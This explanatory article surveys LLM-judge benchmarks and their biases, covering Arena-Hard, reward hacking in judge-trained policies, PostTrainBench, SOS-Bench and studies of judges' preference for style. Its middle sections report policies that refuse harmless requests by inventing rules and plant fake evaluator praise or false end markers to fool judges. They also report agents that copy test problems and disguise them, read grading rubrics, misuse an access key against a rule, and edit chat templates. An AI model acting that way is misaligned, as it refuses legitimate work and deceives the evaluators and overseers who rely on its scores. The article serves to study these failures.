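P(A preferred) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + γ₄x₄ )

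Here β is a model's strength, each x is the relative difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is how strongly that feature sways verdicts. If A's answer has 600 words and B's has 200, the length difference is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200), or 0.5, before the method puts the four features on a common scale. The regression estimates all the strengths and style effects together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone. Length mattered far more than the three kinds of formatting.

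AlpacaEval's length control estimates a separate length effect for each model, while style control uses one set of effects for all of them. The shared effects are estimated from much more data, but they are averages. If voters like one model's long explanations and dislike another's padding, both models get the same correction.

With style control, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, because part of their popularity had come from long and heavily formatted answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the Arena's hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third.

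Arena-Hard's developers then applied the same regression to their judge's verdicts. The correction covers only what a program can count, so it cannot remove a preference for a confident tone, flattery, fashionable vocabulary or a closing assurance that the answer meets every requirement. It also cannot detect text meant to influence the judge. A developer could add a feature for any of these, but only after someone had noticed the problem and found a way to count it. Like length control, the correction can also remove credit for a real merit, such as a numbered list that makes a recipe easier to follow.

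### Version 2

The team released version 2 in April 2025, with new prompts, newer judges and a separate test of creative writing.

| | Version 1 | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Baseline | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Default judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

A score of 50% therefore means that whichever judge did the scoring rated the model as good as o3-mini on the hard prompts, or as good as Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing.

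The two subsets can rank the same models very differently. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scores 68.8% in creative writing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 47.2%, but on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads 27.4% to 12.0%. Gemma may be the better writer and the weaker engineer, but the judge's taste also has more influence on the creative-writing score, because the judge has nothing to check in a poem, while answers to a hard prompt about code often plainly fail.

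### Training small models against a judge

In March 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Meta and Yale University, showed how far a score on version 2 can depart from quality. Developers often train a model, called the policy, by having an LLM judge score its answers and rewarding the high-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues originally set out to test whether judges that reason in writing before scoring train better policies than judges that score at once.

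Answering this requires a standard that is independent of the judge used in training. Human readers would be best, but they could not grade a thousand answers at every stage of dozens of training runs. The researchers therefore used a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in place of the people whose approval a developer wants. They call this reference judge the gold-standard judge, and its verdicts count as correct by definition. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. If a policy's score from its own judge rises while its score from the reference judge falls, the policy is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent.

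The reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9 on instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Its instructions included a warning about answers written to manipulate the judge, because such answers had appeared in a preliminary experiment. The roughly 164,000 scores were used to train judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score, a process called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

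r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) ÷ 81

where s is the reference judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. An exact match earns 1, a miss by three points earns 0.89, and a miss by the full nine points earns 0. An unusable output earns −1. This last stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly. After distillation alone, 5–10% of outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without end, and reinforcement learning cut that to under 1%.

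The researchers trained three small assistants, called policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For each training prompt, the policy wrote eight answers and the judge scored them all. The training method, GRPO, makes answers that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The rewards were fractional. If a judge puts a 60% probability on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, the reward is 7.4, so even a slight shift toward the higher score raises the reward. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. The reference judge then scored each policy at each stage of training on 1,000 prompts not used to train it.

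### Opposite curves from the two kinds of judge

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them. The reference judge's scores rose for a while and then fell steeply. A bigger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting far from the original model, a common safeguard in this kind of training, did not prevent it either.

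Reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters gave the opposite result. Policies trained with them also came close to the maximum score from their own judges, but this time the reference judge's scores kept rising too, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then sharply. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, the reference scores still declined, but less severely. Judged by these scores alone, which was the experiment's own standard, the 4 and 8 billion parameter reasoning judges had solved the problem.

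Liu and colleagues also inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed one strategy. The policy refused the request, however harmless, on the grounds that the platform's rules forbade it. It then inserted a marker suggesting that the answer was over and added what looked like an evaluator's comment praising the refusal. Next it made up a rule banning exactly what the user had asked for and repeated that the refusal was right. In a judgment that the paper prints in full, the reference judge treats the invented rule as real, concludes that a refusal must be correct, and gives the answer a 9.

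The researchers tried to fix this by changing the wording and layout of the reference judge's instructions and adding rules aimed at this pattern. They included rules in the system prompt, which gpt-oss-120b is supposed to prioritize over the text it is grading, but it still failed to detect the trick.

### The same policies on Arena-Hard

A trick that works on one judge might not work on another, so Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard version 2, where the prompts, the judge (GPT-4.1) and the format (pairwise comparison) all differed from those in training. They also trained a second Llama policy with a pairwise judge, rewarding each answer by the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. This took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they did it only on a small scale. Some of the scores are below, next to those of well-known models.

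| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus outscored Gemini 2.5 in creative writing by refusing to write. The pointwise policy did much worse on hard prompts, perhaps because a judge is less easily fooled by a refusal when comparing it with a working solution. It still scored 39.1%, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 27.4%.

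The pairwise policy did nearly as well as o3 on both subsets, with a strategy suited to comparisons. It answered the request but surrounded the answer with false end markers and repeated praise. It also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. The judge, GPT-4.1, tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and marked the baseline's answer down for missing them. As a result, GPT-4.1 scored this policy's answers higher than its own.

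The pairwise policy's scores of 90.8% and 86.2% include style control. Without it, the policy beat the baseline more than 95% of the time on both subsets. Style control removed some of the advantage the policy gained from length and formatting, but the policy still ranked second because none of the four style features captures an invented requirement.

The null model that topped AlpacaEval was a deliberate attack, but the strategies in Liu and colleagues' study emerged undesigned from an ordinary training method. The policies had never trained on Arena-Hard or against GPT-4.1. A developer could produce such a model by accident and see only an excellent score. Reading a few answers would expose the problem, as it would with the null model, but a subtler version, such as a good answer with slightly inflated claims about itself, would be much harder to catch.

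### Why high agreement gave no warning

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues tested how well the small judges matched the reference judge on 738 answers. The results below show Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied by 100) next to what later happened to the policies.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
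| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | keep rising |

All five would pass as excellent judges, but their agreement scores don't predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement used a rubric that the reference judge wrote for each prompt, and the policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. The judge with the lowest agreement in the table produced policies that the reference judge scored very highly.

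One reason is that the agreement test used ordinary answers from a range of existing models, while training searches for unusual ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge award a 9 by mistake. A test with 738 answers would most likely include none, and the judge would look reliable. But a policy writes more than a million answers in 1,200 steps, so it would produce the phrase about a hundred times even if training never changed how it writes. Each undeserved 9 also makes the policy more likely to use the phrase again, so the error becomes common during training.

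This explains the results with non-reasoning judges, where the reference judge still detected that the answers had become bad. With the distilled reasoning judges, the reference judge missed this too. Testing those judges again on the policy's new answers would not have helped, since both judges would have agreed on high marks. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably also learns to miss the same flaws, so a bad answer that gets high marks from the small judge tends to get them from the large one. Two other results fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues left out distillation, the policies scored well only with their own judge. When they distilled much shorter reasoning (about 43 tokens on average, compared with 982 for the standard judge), reward hacking as measured by the reference judge became more severe.

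Checking a trained model with a second, stronger judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least when the first judge learned from the second. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated the trained model's answers.

The study used a single reference judge, and its Arena-Hard results come from one outside judge, released in April 2025, which limits how widely the findings apply. These particular tricks may not work on later models. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. So judge-based training will not always produce a model that tops a leaderboard. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive answers, updating their instructions as new tricks appear and combining several judges, but they did not test these remedies.

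### Judge scores as targets

Researchers regularly cite Arena-Hard scores as proof that a training method works. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, an ICLR 2026 paper, describes improving models with feedback from an LLM judge that has access to good reference answers. It reports scores of 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard for Llama-3-8B, and 70.0% and 74.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method may well produce better answers, and a judge that can consult a reference is less likely to accept factual errors. But when one LLM judge supplies the training signal and another measures the result, part of the gain in score can come from tastes the two judges share.

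*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) makes the benchmark score the explicit goal. It measures whether AI agents can do post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets one base model, one target benchmark, internet access, a single H100 graphics processor and ten hours. It must find or create its own training data, write the code and submit a trained model. It may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or substitute a different model. An LLM judge inspects each run for violations, and any flagged run gets the untrained model's score.

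There are four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, which makes 28 combinations. Five of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, in mathematics, science, coding and the use of software tools. GPT-5-mini judges the remaining two:

- ArenaHard-Writing takes the creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard version 2 but compares answers with those of Qwen3-1.7B, a far weaker baseline than Gemini 2.0 Flash.
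- HealthBench-Easy consists of 245 conversations from HealthBench, in which a judge applies criteria that physicians wrote. Rank and colleagues chose conversations with at least five turns, criteria for completeness and no more than two criteria that subtract points.

Both changes make the tests easier for small models, so the scores are not comparable with those on the original benchmarks. The limit on negative criteria also means that adding material to an answer carries little risk of lowering its score.

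The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training brings small gains. Each weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score). ArenaHard-Writing makes up about 9% of the total weight and HealthBench-Easy about 18%. The table shows the average over the four base models, in percent, with the standard deviation for agents that Rank and colleagues ran three times.

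| | ArenaHard-Writing | HealthBench-Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' official assistants | 70.2 | 43.3 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.8 ± 5.2 | 18.8 ± 3.7 | 23.2 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 10.1 ± 7.5 | 17.3 ± 7.0 | 20.2 ± 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Base models, shown a few examples | 7.2 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Base models, no examples | 1.3 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

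Opus 4.6 doubled the base models' score for health advice, but the same untrained models did slightly better when the prompt contained a few worked examples. So much of the agents' gain on the two judged tests came from getting the models to answer in a sensible form, which a good prompt can also do. Writing scores remained very far below the official assistants' 70.2%. On the test of using software tools, by contrast, Opus 4.6 raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%, compared with 85.0% for the official models.

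The agents barely tried the method that worked for Liu and colleagues, so these results don't show that judges are hard to please. Nearly all of the agents used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The few that tried reinforcement learning used it on tasks with checkable answers and never rewarded a model with a judge's score. Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with a single use of DPO on the writing test. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents also had much less computing power. They had ten processor-hours, while Liu and colleagues' longest runs used about 7,700 (64 processors for about 120 hours).

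### Cheating on the way to a score

The agents found other ways to raise their scores. In a later round of checks, the LLM judge flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6, the best performer, committed 12 of them in 84 runs, mostly by copying problems from a coding test into its training data. In one case it also renamed the copied functions, which made them harder to spot. The judge flagged no violations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts are estimates because the judge can miss violations or flag innocent runs.

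Both of the judged benchmarks were affected. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, read the HealthBench evaluation files, extracted the themes and the physicians' criteria, and wrote training data to match. Rubric criteria are closer to an answer key than a judge's general taste is, so an agent that can read them can target the exact points being graded. A model trained on this data could score well on those 245 conversations without getting better at helping patients with other problems.

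On the writing test, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training examples. It had an access key only so that GPT-5-mini could judge the answers. After hours of training that produced garbled text, it used the key to generate training examples anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. Training a small model on examples from a stronger one is common and often effective, so the resulting improvement could have been real, but it would have been weak evidence of the agent's ability to work within the rules.

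*PostTrainBench* appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, and its developers have kept adding agents. According to the project's leaderboard, they re-ran several agents' entries on March 3 because some agents had edited the chat template, the fixed text wrapped around every user message. Changing this text can affect every answer without any improvement from training. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on April 24, 2026. Two entries for GPT-5.5 followed on April 29, one of them from runs in which a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped before its ten hours were up.

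## SOS-Bench: do judges' preferences track facts and safety?

The small models that Liu and colleagues trained reached high Arena-Hard scores through tricks that no user would welcome. Most developers who report such scores use ordinary training methods, and they often present a gain as proof that a model has become more helpful, accurate or harmless. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested that assumption by scoring models with both an LLM judge and tests that have known answers.

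### Nineteen tests with known answers

SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark", combines 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 questions in total. They cover three areas:

- World knowledge has 22,550 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, science and reasoning.
- Instruction following has 740 prompts with constraints that the answer must respect.
- Safety has 129,090 items, on matters such as refusing harmful requests, recognising toxic language and avoiding social stereotypes.

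Feuer and colleagues use these areas as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They count one model as more honest than another if it knows more, because a model cannot tell the truth without knowing it. But a knowledgeable model can still flatter users, and a model can be honest about how little it knows. The safety score also relies heavily on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, which supplies 58,500 of the safety items and makes up 45% of the score if every item counts equally. SOS-Bench therefore measures proxies too, but it doesn't reward answers for sounding better.

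### Judge scores beside test scores

Before using SOS-Bench, Feuer and colleagues compared how four public leaderboards scored eight leading models of the time. The leaderboards were Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena, and two collections of tests with known answers, HELM and LiveBench. The table shows how closely each pair of leaderboards' scores correlate (1 is a perfect correlation, 0 is none).

| | HELM | LiveBench | Chatbot Arena |
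|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | 0.65 | |
| LiveBench | 0.94 | | |

"Style Outweighs Substance" concludes that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, instruction following and safety. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because with only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

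The paper's training comparisons are more informative. Most started from the base model Llama-3-8B, and they covered both usual stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, larger datasets gave higher scores in all three areas of SOS-Bench. Arena-Hard was the only measure that did not follow this pattern. Variety also mattered. Training on 2.8 million coding examples gave a coding score of 5.3%, while training on Bagel, a general dataset of 4 million examples, gave 18.6%.

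For the other stage, preference optimisation, Feuer and colleagues applied the most common method, DPO, to three fine-tuned models. The scores are percentages.

| Fine-tuning data | DPO | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | no | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| | yes | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | no | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
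| | yes | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | no | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| | yes | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score. Its safety score rose by 5 points, but its world knowledge score fell by 1.8, and the gain in instruction following was within the margin of error. Before DPO, the Tulu model beat the Magpie model in all three areas of SOS-Bench, yet the judge scored Tulu at 4.3% and Magpie at 18.0%. Magpie's training examples came from a finished chat assistant, so the model may have learned the assistant's polished manner but not its knowledge.

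Feuer and colleagues also tried four alternatives to DPO on the UltraChat model. Every method raised the Arena-Hard score, but none improved on the starting model in all three areas. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard and safety scores but the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following.

### Which quality predicted the overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions to find out what the judge was rewarding. They asked it to compare each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They defined good style as varied, friendly writing without needless lists or pat summaries, and told the judge not to favour longer answers. They gave these instructions to four judges, then calculated how closely the evaluated models' scores on each quality correlated with their overall scores.

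| Quality | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues infer that judges prioritize style over facts and safety, but other explanations also fit these numbers. The correlations compare whole models, and a stronger model tends to be better at most things. Each judge also gave all its verdicts in one reply, with style last in the list, just before the overall verdict. A judge that had already picked a winner may have rated that answer's style higher to match. In 12,000 of GPT-4o's individual judgments, the ratings for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together. Most of the models had nearly the same safety score, so safety could explain little of the difference in judges' preferences.

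A further experiment avoids some of these problems by changing the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues made four altered versions of the answers from the Magpie model trained with DPO, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The model's score fell by 8% when the wording was repetitive, 13% when each answer contained a reversed fact, 63% when the answers were compressed as far as possible, and 96% when the tone was sarcastic and rude. These drops are relative, so an original score of 40% would fall to about 35% with the factual errors and to less than 2% with the sarcastic tone.

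Few users would prefer a polite wrong answer to a rude correct one, so this is the paper's best evidence that the judge weighs criteria badly. But the changes differed in size. In the paper's printed example, the factual error is one reversed sentence in a page of advice about building a chatbot, while the sarcasm runs through the whole page. The compressed versions had also lost helpful tips and code comments, which some users would miss. Nobody checked whether the judge failed to detect the errors or detected them and gave them little weight, and a more knowledgeable judge would solve only the first problem.

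The judges and models are now old. Arena-Hard's standard judge in these experiments was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The newest of the four judges in the test of separate qualities was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and most of the tested models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Feuer and colleagues used only one LLM-judged benchmark, Arena-Hard, and warn against assuming that every other one has the same bias.

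### A mistaken judge, or a merit the tests miss?

A weak match between judge scores and test scores may mean the judge is wrong. It may also mean the judge rewards something valuable the tests leave out, such as a clear explanation.

The judge seems to be wrong, because it treats factual errors leniently and gave a low score to the Tulu model, which did better than Magpie in every area that SOS-Bench covers. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's technical questions with questions from popular non-technical Reddit forums, the ranking of models hardly changed. They think this suggests that the judge responds more to a general manner of answering than to knowledge of the subject, although a model that is better all round would also keep its rank.

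However, Arena-Hard's ranking correlates at 0.81 with the votes of people who used the models. None of the 19 tests measures whether a beginner could follow an explanation or whether a letter has the right tone. A model can improve at both without learning any new facts, and DPO may have had this effect. The judge also doesn't reward every embellishment. When Feuer and colleagues added real references to a model's answers, the model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

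Agreement with voters is only weak support for the judge, though, because voters also respond to presentation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built a predictor that compares two answers using only surface features, such as length. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Voters may still have had good reasons for those votes, since better models in that data also tended to write fuller answers.

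To separate the two explanations, researchers can reword a text without changing its meaning, and then change its meaning with almost the same wording. A good judge should change its verdict only in the second case. Chen and colleagues tried both with seven judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct answer. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that didn't change the answer, but changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that did. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than when it made the claim more emphatic ("substantially and consistently improves"). A judge can therefore pass tests for style bias and still miss most changes in substance.

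### Style, length and position in five newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges between April and June 2025 for style, length, position and self-preference bias. To test for style bias, each judge compared 50 pairs of answers. Each pair contained two versions of the same answer, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold type. The judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted version. The length score is calculated the same way, from 50 pairs in which one answer contained extra words but no new facts.

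| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter | Agreement with MT-Bench voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% |

Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 and was the largest bias for most of the judges, but Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger than its preference for formatting. Claude leaned towards the shorter answer, so a correction that assumes every judge prefers longer answers would be wrong for it. When Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges picked the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so they could recognise missing content even though three of them also preferred padded answers.

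Formatting can help a reader, so Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of the style pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the LLM judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases and GPT-4o in 53%. This suggests that most of the LLM judges like formatting more than people do, but there were only two human annotators, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. Style bias was also strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score, for example, was 1.00 in mathematics and 0.25 in creative writing. Part of this preference may be sensible, because lists and headings are more useful in a worked solution than in a story.

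Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, but this was measured on pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as ties. The judges no longer consistently preferred one position, but when the answers differed, many verdicts on close pairs still depended on the order. When verdicts that contradicted each other after the answers were swapped counted as ties, the share of ties in GPT-4o's MT-Bench verdicts rose from 4% to 21%.

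### Which mitigations held up

Soumik compared a baseline plain prompt with eight other ways of running a judge, including swapping the order of the answers, asking for step-by-step reasoning, supplying a general rubric, giving the judge a reference answer and taking a majority vote. The main analysis compared four of the eight with the plain prompt for each of the five judges, using 400 human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench. With 20 comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so Soumik applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

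The most successful method combined step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and swapped order. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with voters from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, and both gains remained significant after the correction. A third gain, Claude's rise to 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning alone, remained significant in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004). Soumik counts three significant gains in the abstract but two in the discussion. No method clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, though the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 4 to 5 points or more.

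The best method also depends on the data. The LLMBar benchmark pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. On 200 of these pairs, swapping the order lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because its verdicts sometimes conflicted, which turned a correct verdict into a tie. The combined method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, although it had helped Llama on MT-Bench. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

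A method could raise a judge's agreement with voters and also increase its style bias. The combined method gave Claude its gain of 11.5 points on MT-Bench, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and changed its slight preference for short answers to a slight preference for long ones. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced style bias to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method reduced the preference for length for every judge. A developer who picks a method by agreement alone could choose one that makes the judge more easily swayed by formatting.

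### The same science in different wording

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduced SciStyleBench, which tests how wording affects the scores that LLM judges give to research ideas. The researchers took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, by adding words, grand visions, overconfidence or claims of novelty. Others changed the science, by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding real substance. A few did both, for example by describing an empty idea in impressive language. Two annotators checked a sample of the style-only versions and found that about nine in ten kept both the scientific content and the apparent quality of the original.

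The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures from the scores. Style sensitivity is the average difference in score between a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase, and should be low. Substance recognition is the share of pairs in which the scientifically stronger version scored higher. The third measure is how often a strong idea in plain words outscored a weak one in persuasive language. The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges.

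| Method | Style sensitivity | Substance recognition | Plain strong idea beats dressed-up weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Prompt to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Trained style detector | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

In half of the cases, the judges did not score the better science higher. Ties count as failures, so the 50.4% figure does not mean that they were guessing. Style affected clarity scores the most, which is partly justified, since a wordy text may really be less clear. It affected feasibility scores the second most, although a more confident tone does not make an experiment more feasible.

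One specialised judge, OpenReviewer, shows why low style sensitivity is not enough. When the judges also received background literature from the idea's field, its style sensitivity was only 0.078, but it never scored the better science higher. It gave almost everything the same score, which Chen and colleagues warn can make a judge look unbiased.

Asking judges to consider the influence of style helped little. A small detector model worked better. It names the style of a text, estimates how far it departs from neutral and adds an instruction for the judge not to reward it. Judges then recognized substance much better. Their style sensitivity fell slightly overall, but only because of the weakest judge, Llama-3.1-8B. The average for the other three rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46. The detector was also trained on restyled ideas of this kind, so it may do less well with unanticipated styles.

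These effects matter when a research group uses a judge to decide which ideas to pursue. Among 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the places in the judges' top five and 15.9% of those in the top thirty.

### Different tastes in citations

Unlike SciStyleBench, which controls the wording, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, also August 2026) studies natural answers to scientific questions. Its main data set, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs of answers with citations, along with the preferences of 102 researchers. Four openly available judges compared the same pairs in both orders. A regression then estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its chance of winning, with the other features held equal. The table shows the change in that chance, in percentage points, when an answer's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

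| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater variety of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Greater length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| More content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Three of the judges favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no clear preference. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to evaluate answers, showed no preference about length but strongly tended to rate answers with many citations lower. Switching judges would therefore reward a different way of writing. An instruction to ignore length changed only 1% to 3% of the verdicts. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that the citations influenced the verdicts.

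Hou and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses a judge by its accuracy alone can miss such differences. They do not report each judge's accuracy, but Soumik's results provide an example. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each agreed with 65.0% of the MT-Bench votes, yet Llama strongly preferred longer answers and GPT-4o did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 66.0% and had a style bias more than seven times GPT-4o's.

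People's preferences also vary with the setting. In a second data set, ResearchQA (169 pairs), human annotators strongly favoured longer answers (+21.4 points). They also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list (−10.1 points). None of the four judges clearly did the same. The annotators could open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the text.

The judges did react when Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists directly. Scrambled titles and false publication years made an answer less likely to win. But false years in the past reduced an answer's chance of winning more than years in the future did, even though a future date is obviously an error.

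## WritingBench and Creative Writing v3: scoring prose, and what writers and readers say

Wording is much of what a user asks for in a short story or a wedding speech, whereas a judge shouldn't reward polished wording in a scientific answer. A statistical correction for style would therefore remove part of the quality of a story or speech along with the bias. In two writing benchmarks from 2025, the judge assesses the prose itself. WritingBench covers mainly professional and school writing and uses separate criteria for every request. Creative Writing v3 covers short fiction and ranks models by comparing their stories in pairs.

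### WritingBench: five criteria for each request

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 requests from six domains: literature and art (242), finance and business (238), politics and law (226), advertising and marketing (195), academic and engineering work (187) and education (151). Only a fifth of the requests are literary, so a high score mostly reflects documents such as tender proposals and white papers.

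Two language models drafted the requests and then made them more demanding, for example by asking for a tone that children would understand, a particular conference template or a 500-word limit. Thirty paid annotators found source documents for the requests, such as financial statements, and five experts rewrote unrealistic requests. Including its documents, the average request is 1,546 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the longest is more than 19,000.

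For each request in WritingBench, a language model writes five criteria and describes what earns a high or low score on each. The judge scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the final score is the average. For a letter recalling a faulty kettle, one criterion might be whether customers can tell how to return it, which a fixed list of general criteria such as fluency and coherence would not include.

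Wu and colleagues tested whether the tailored criteria help. Five annotators with a background in linguistics compared two answers to each of 300 requests and could declare a tie. The table shows how often each judge agreed with them.

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all requests | 69% | 65% | |
| The same within each domain | 40% | 59% | |
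| Generated for each request | 79% | 87% | 83% |

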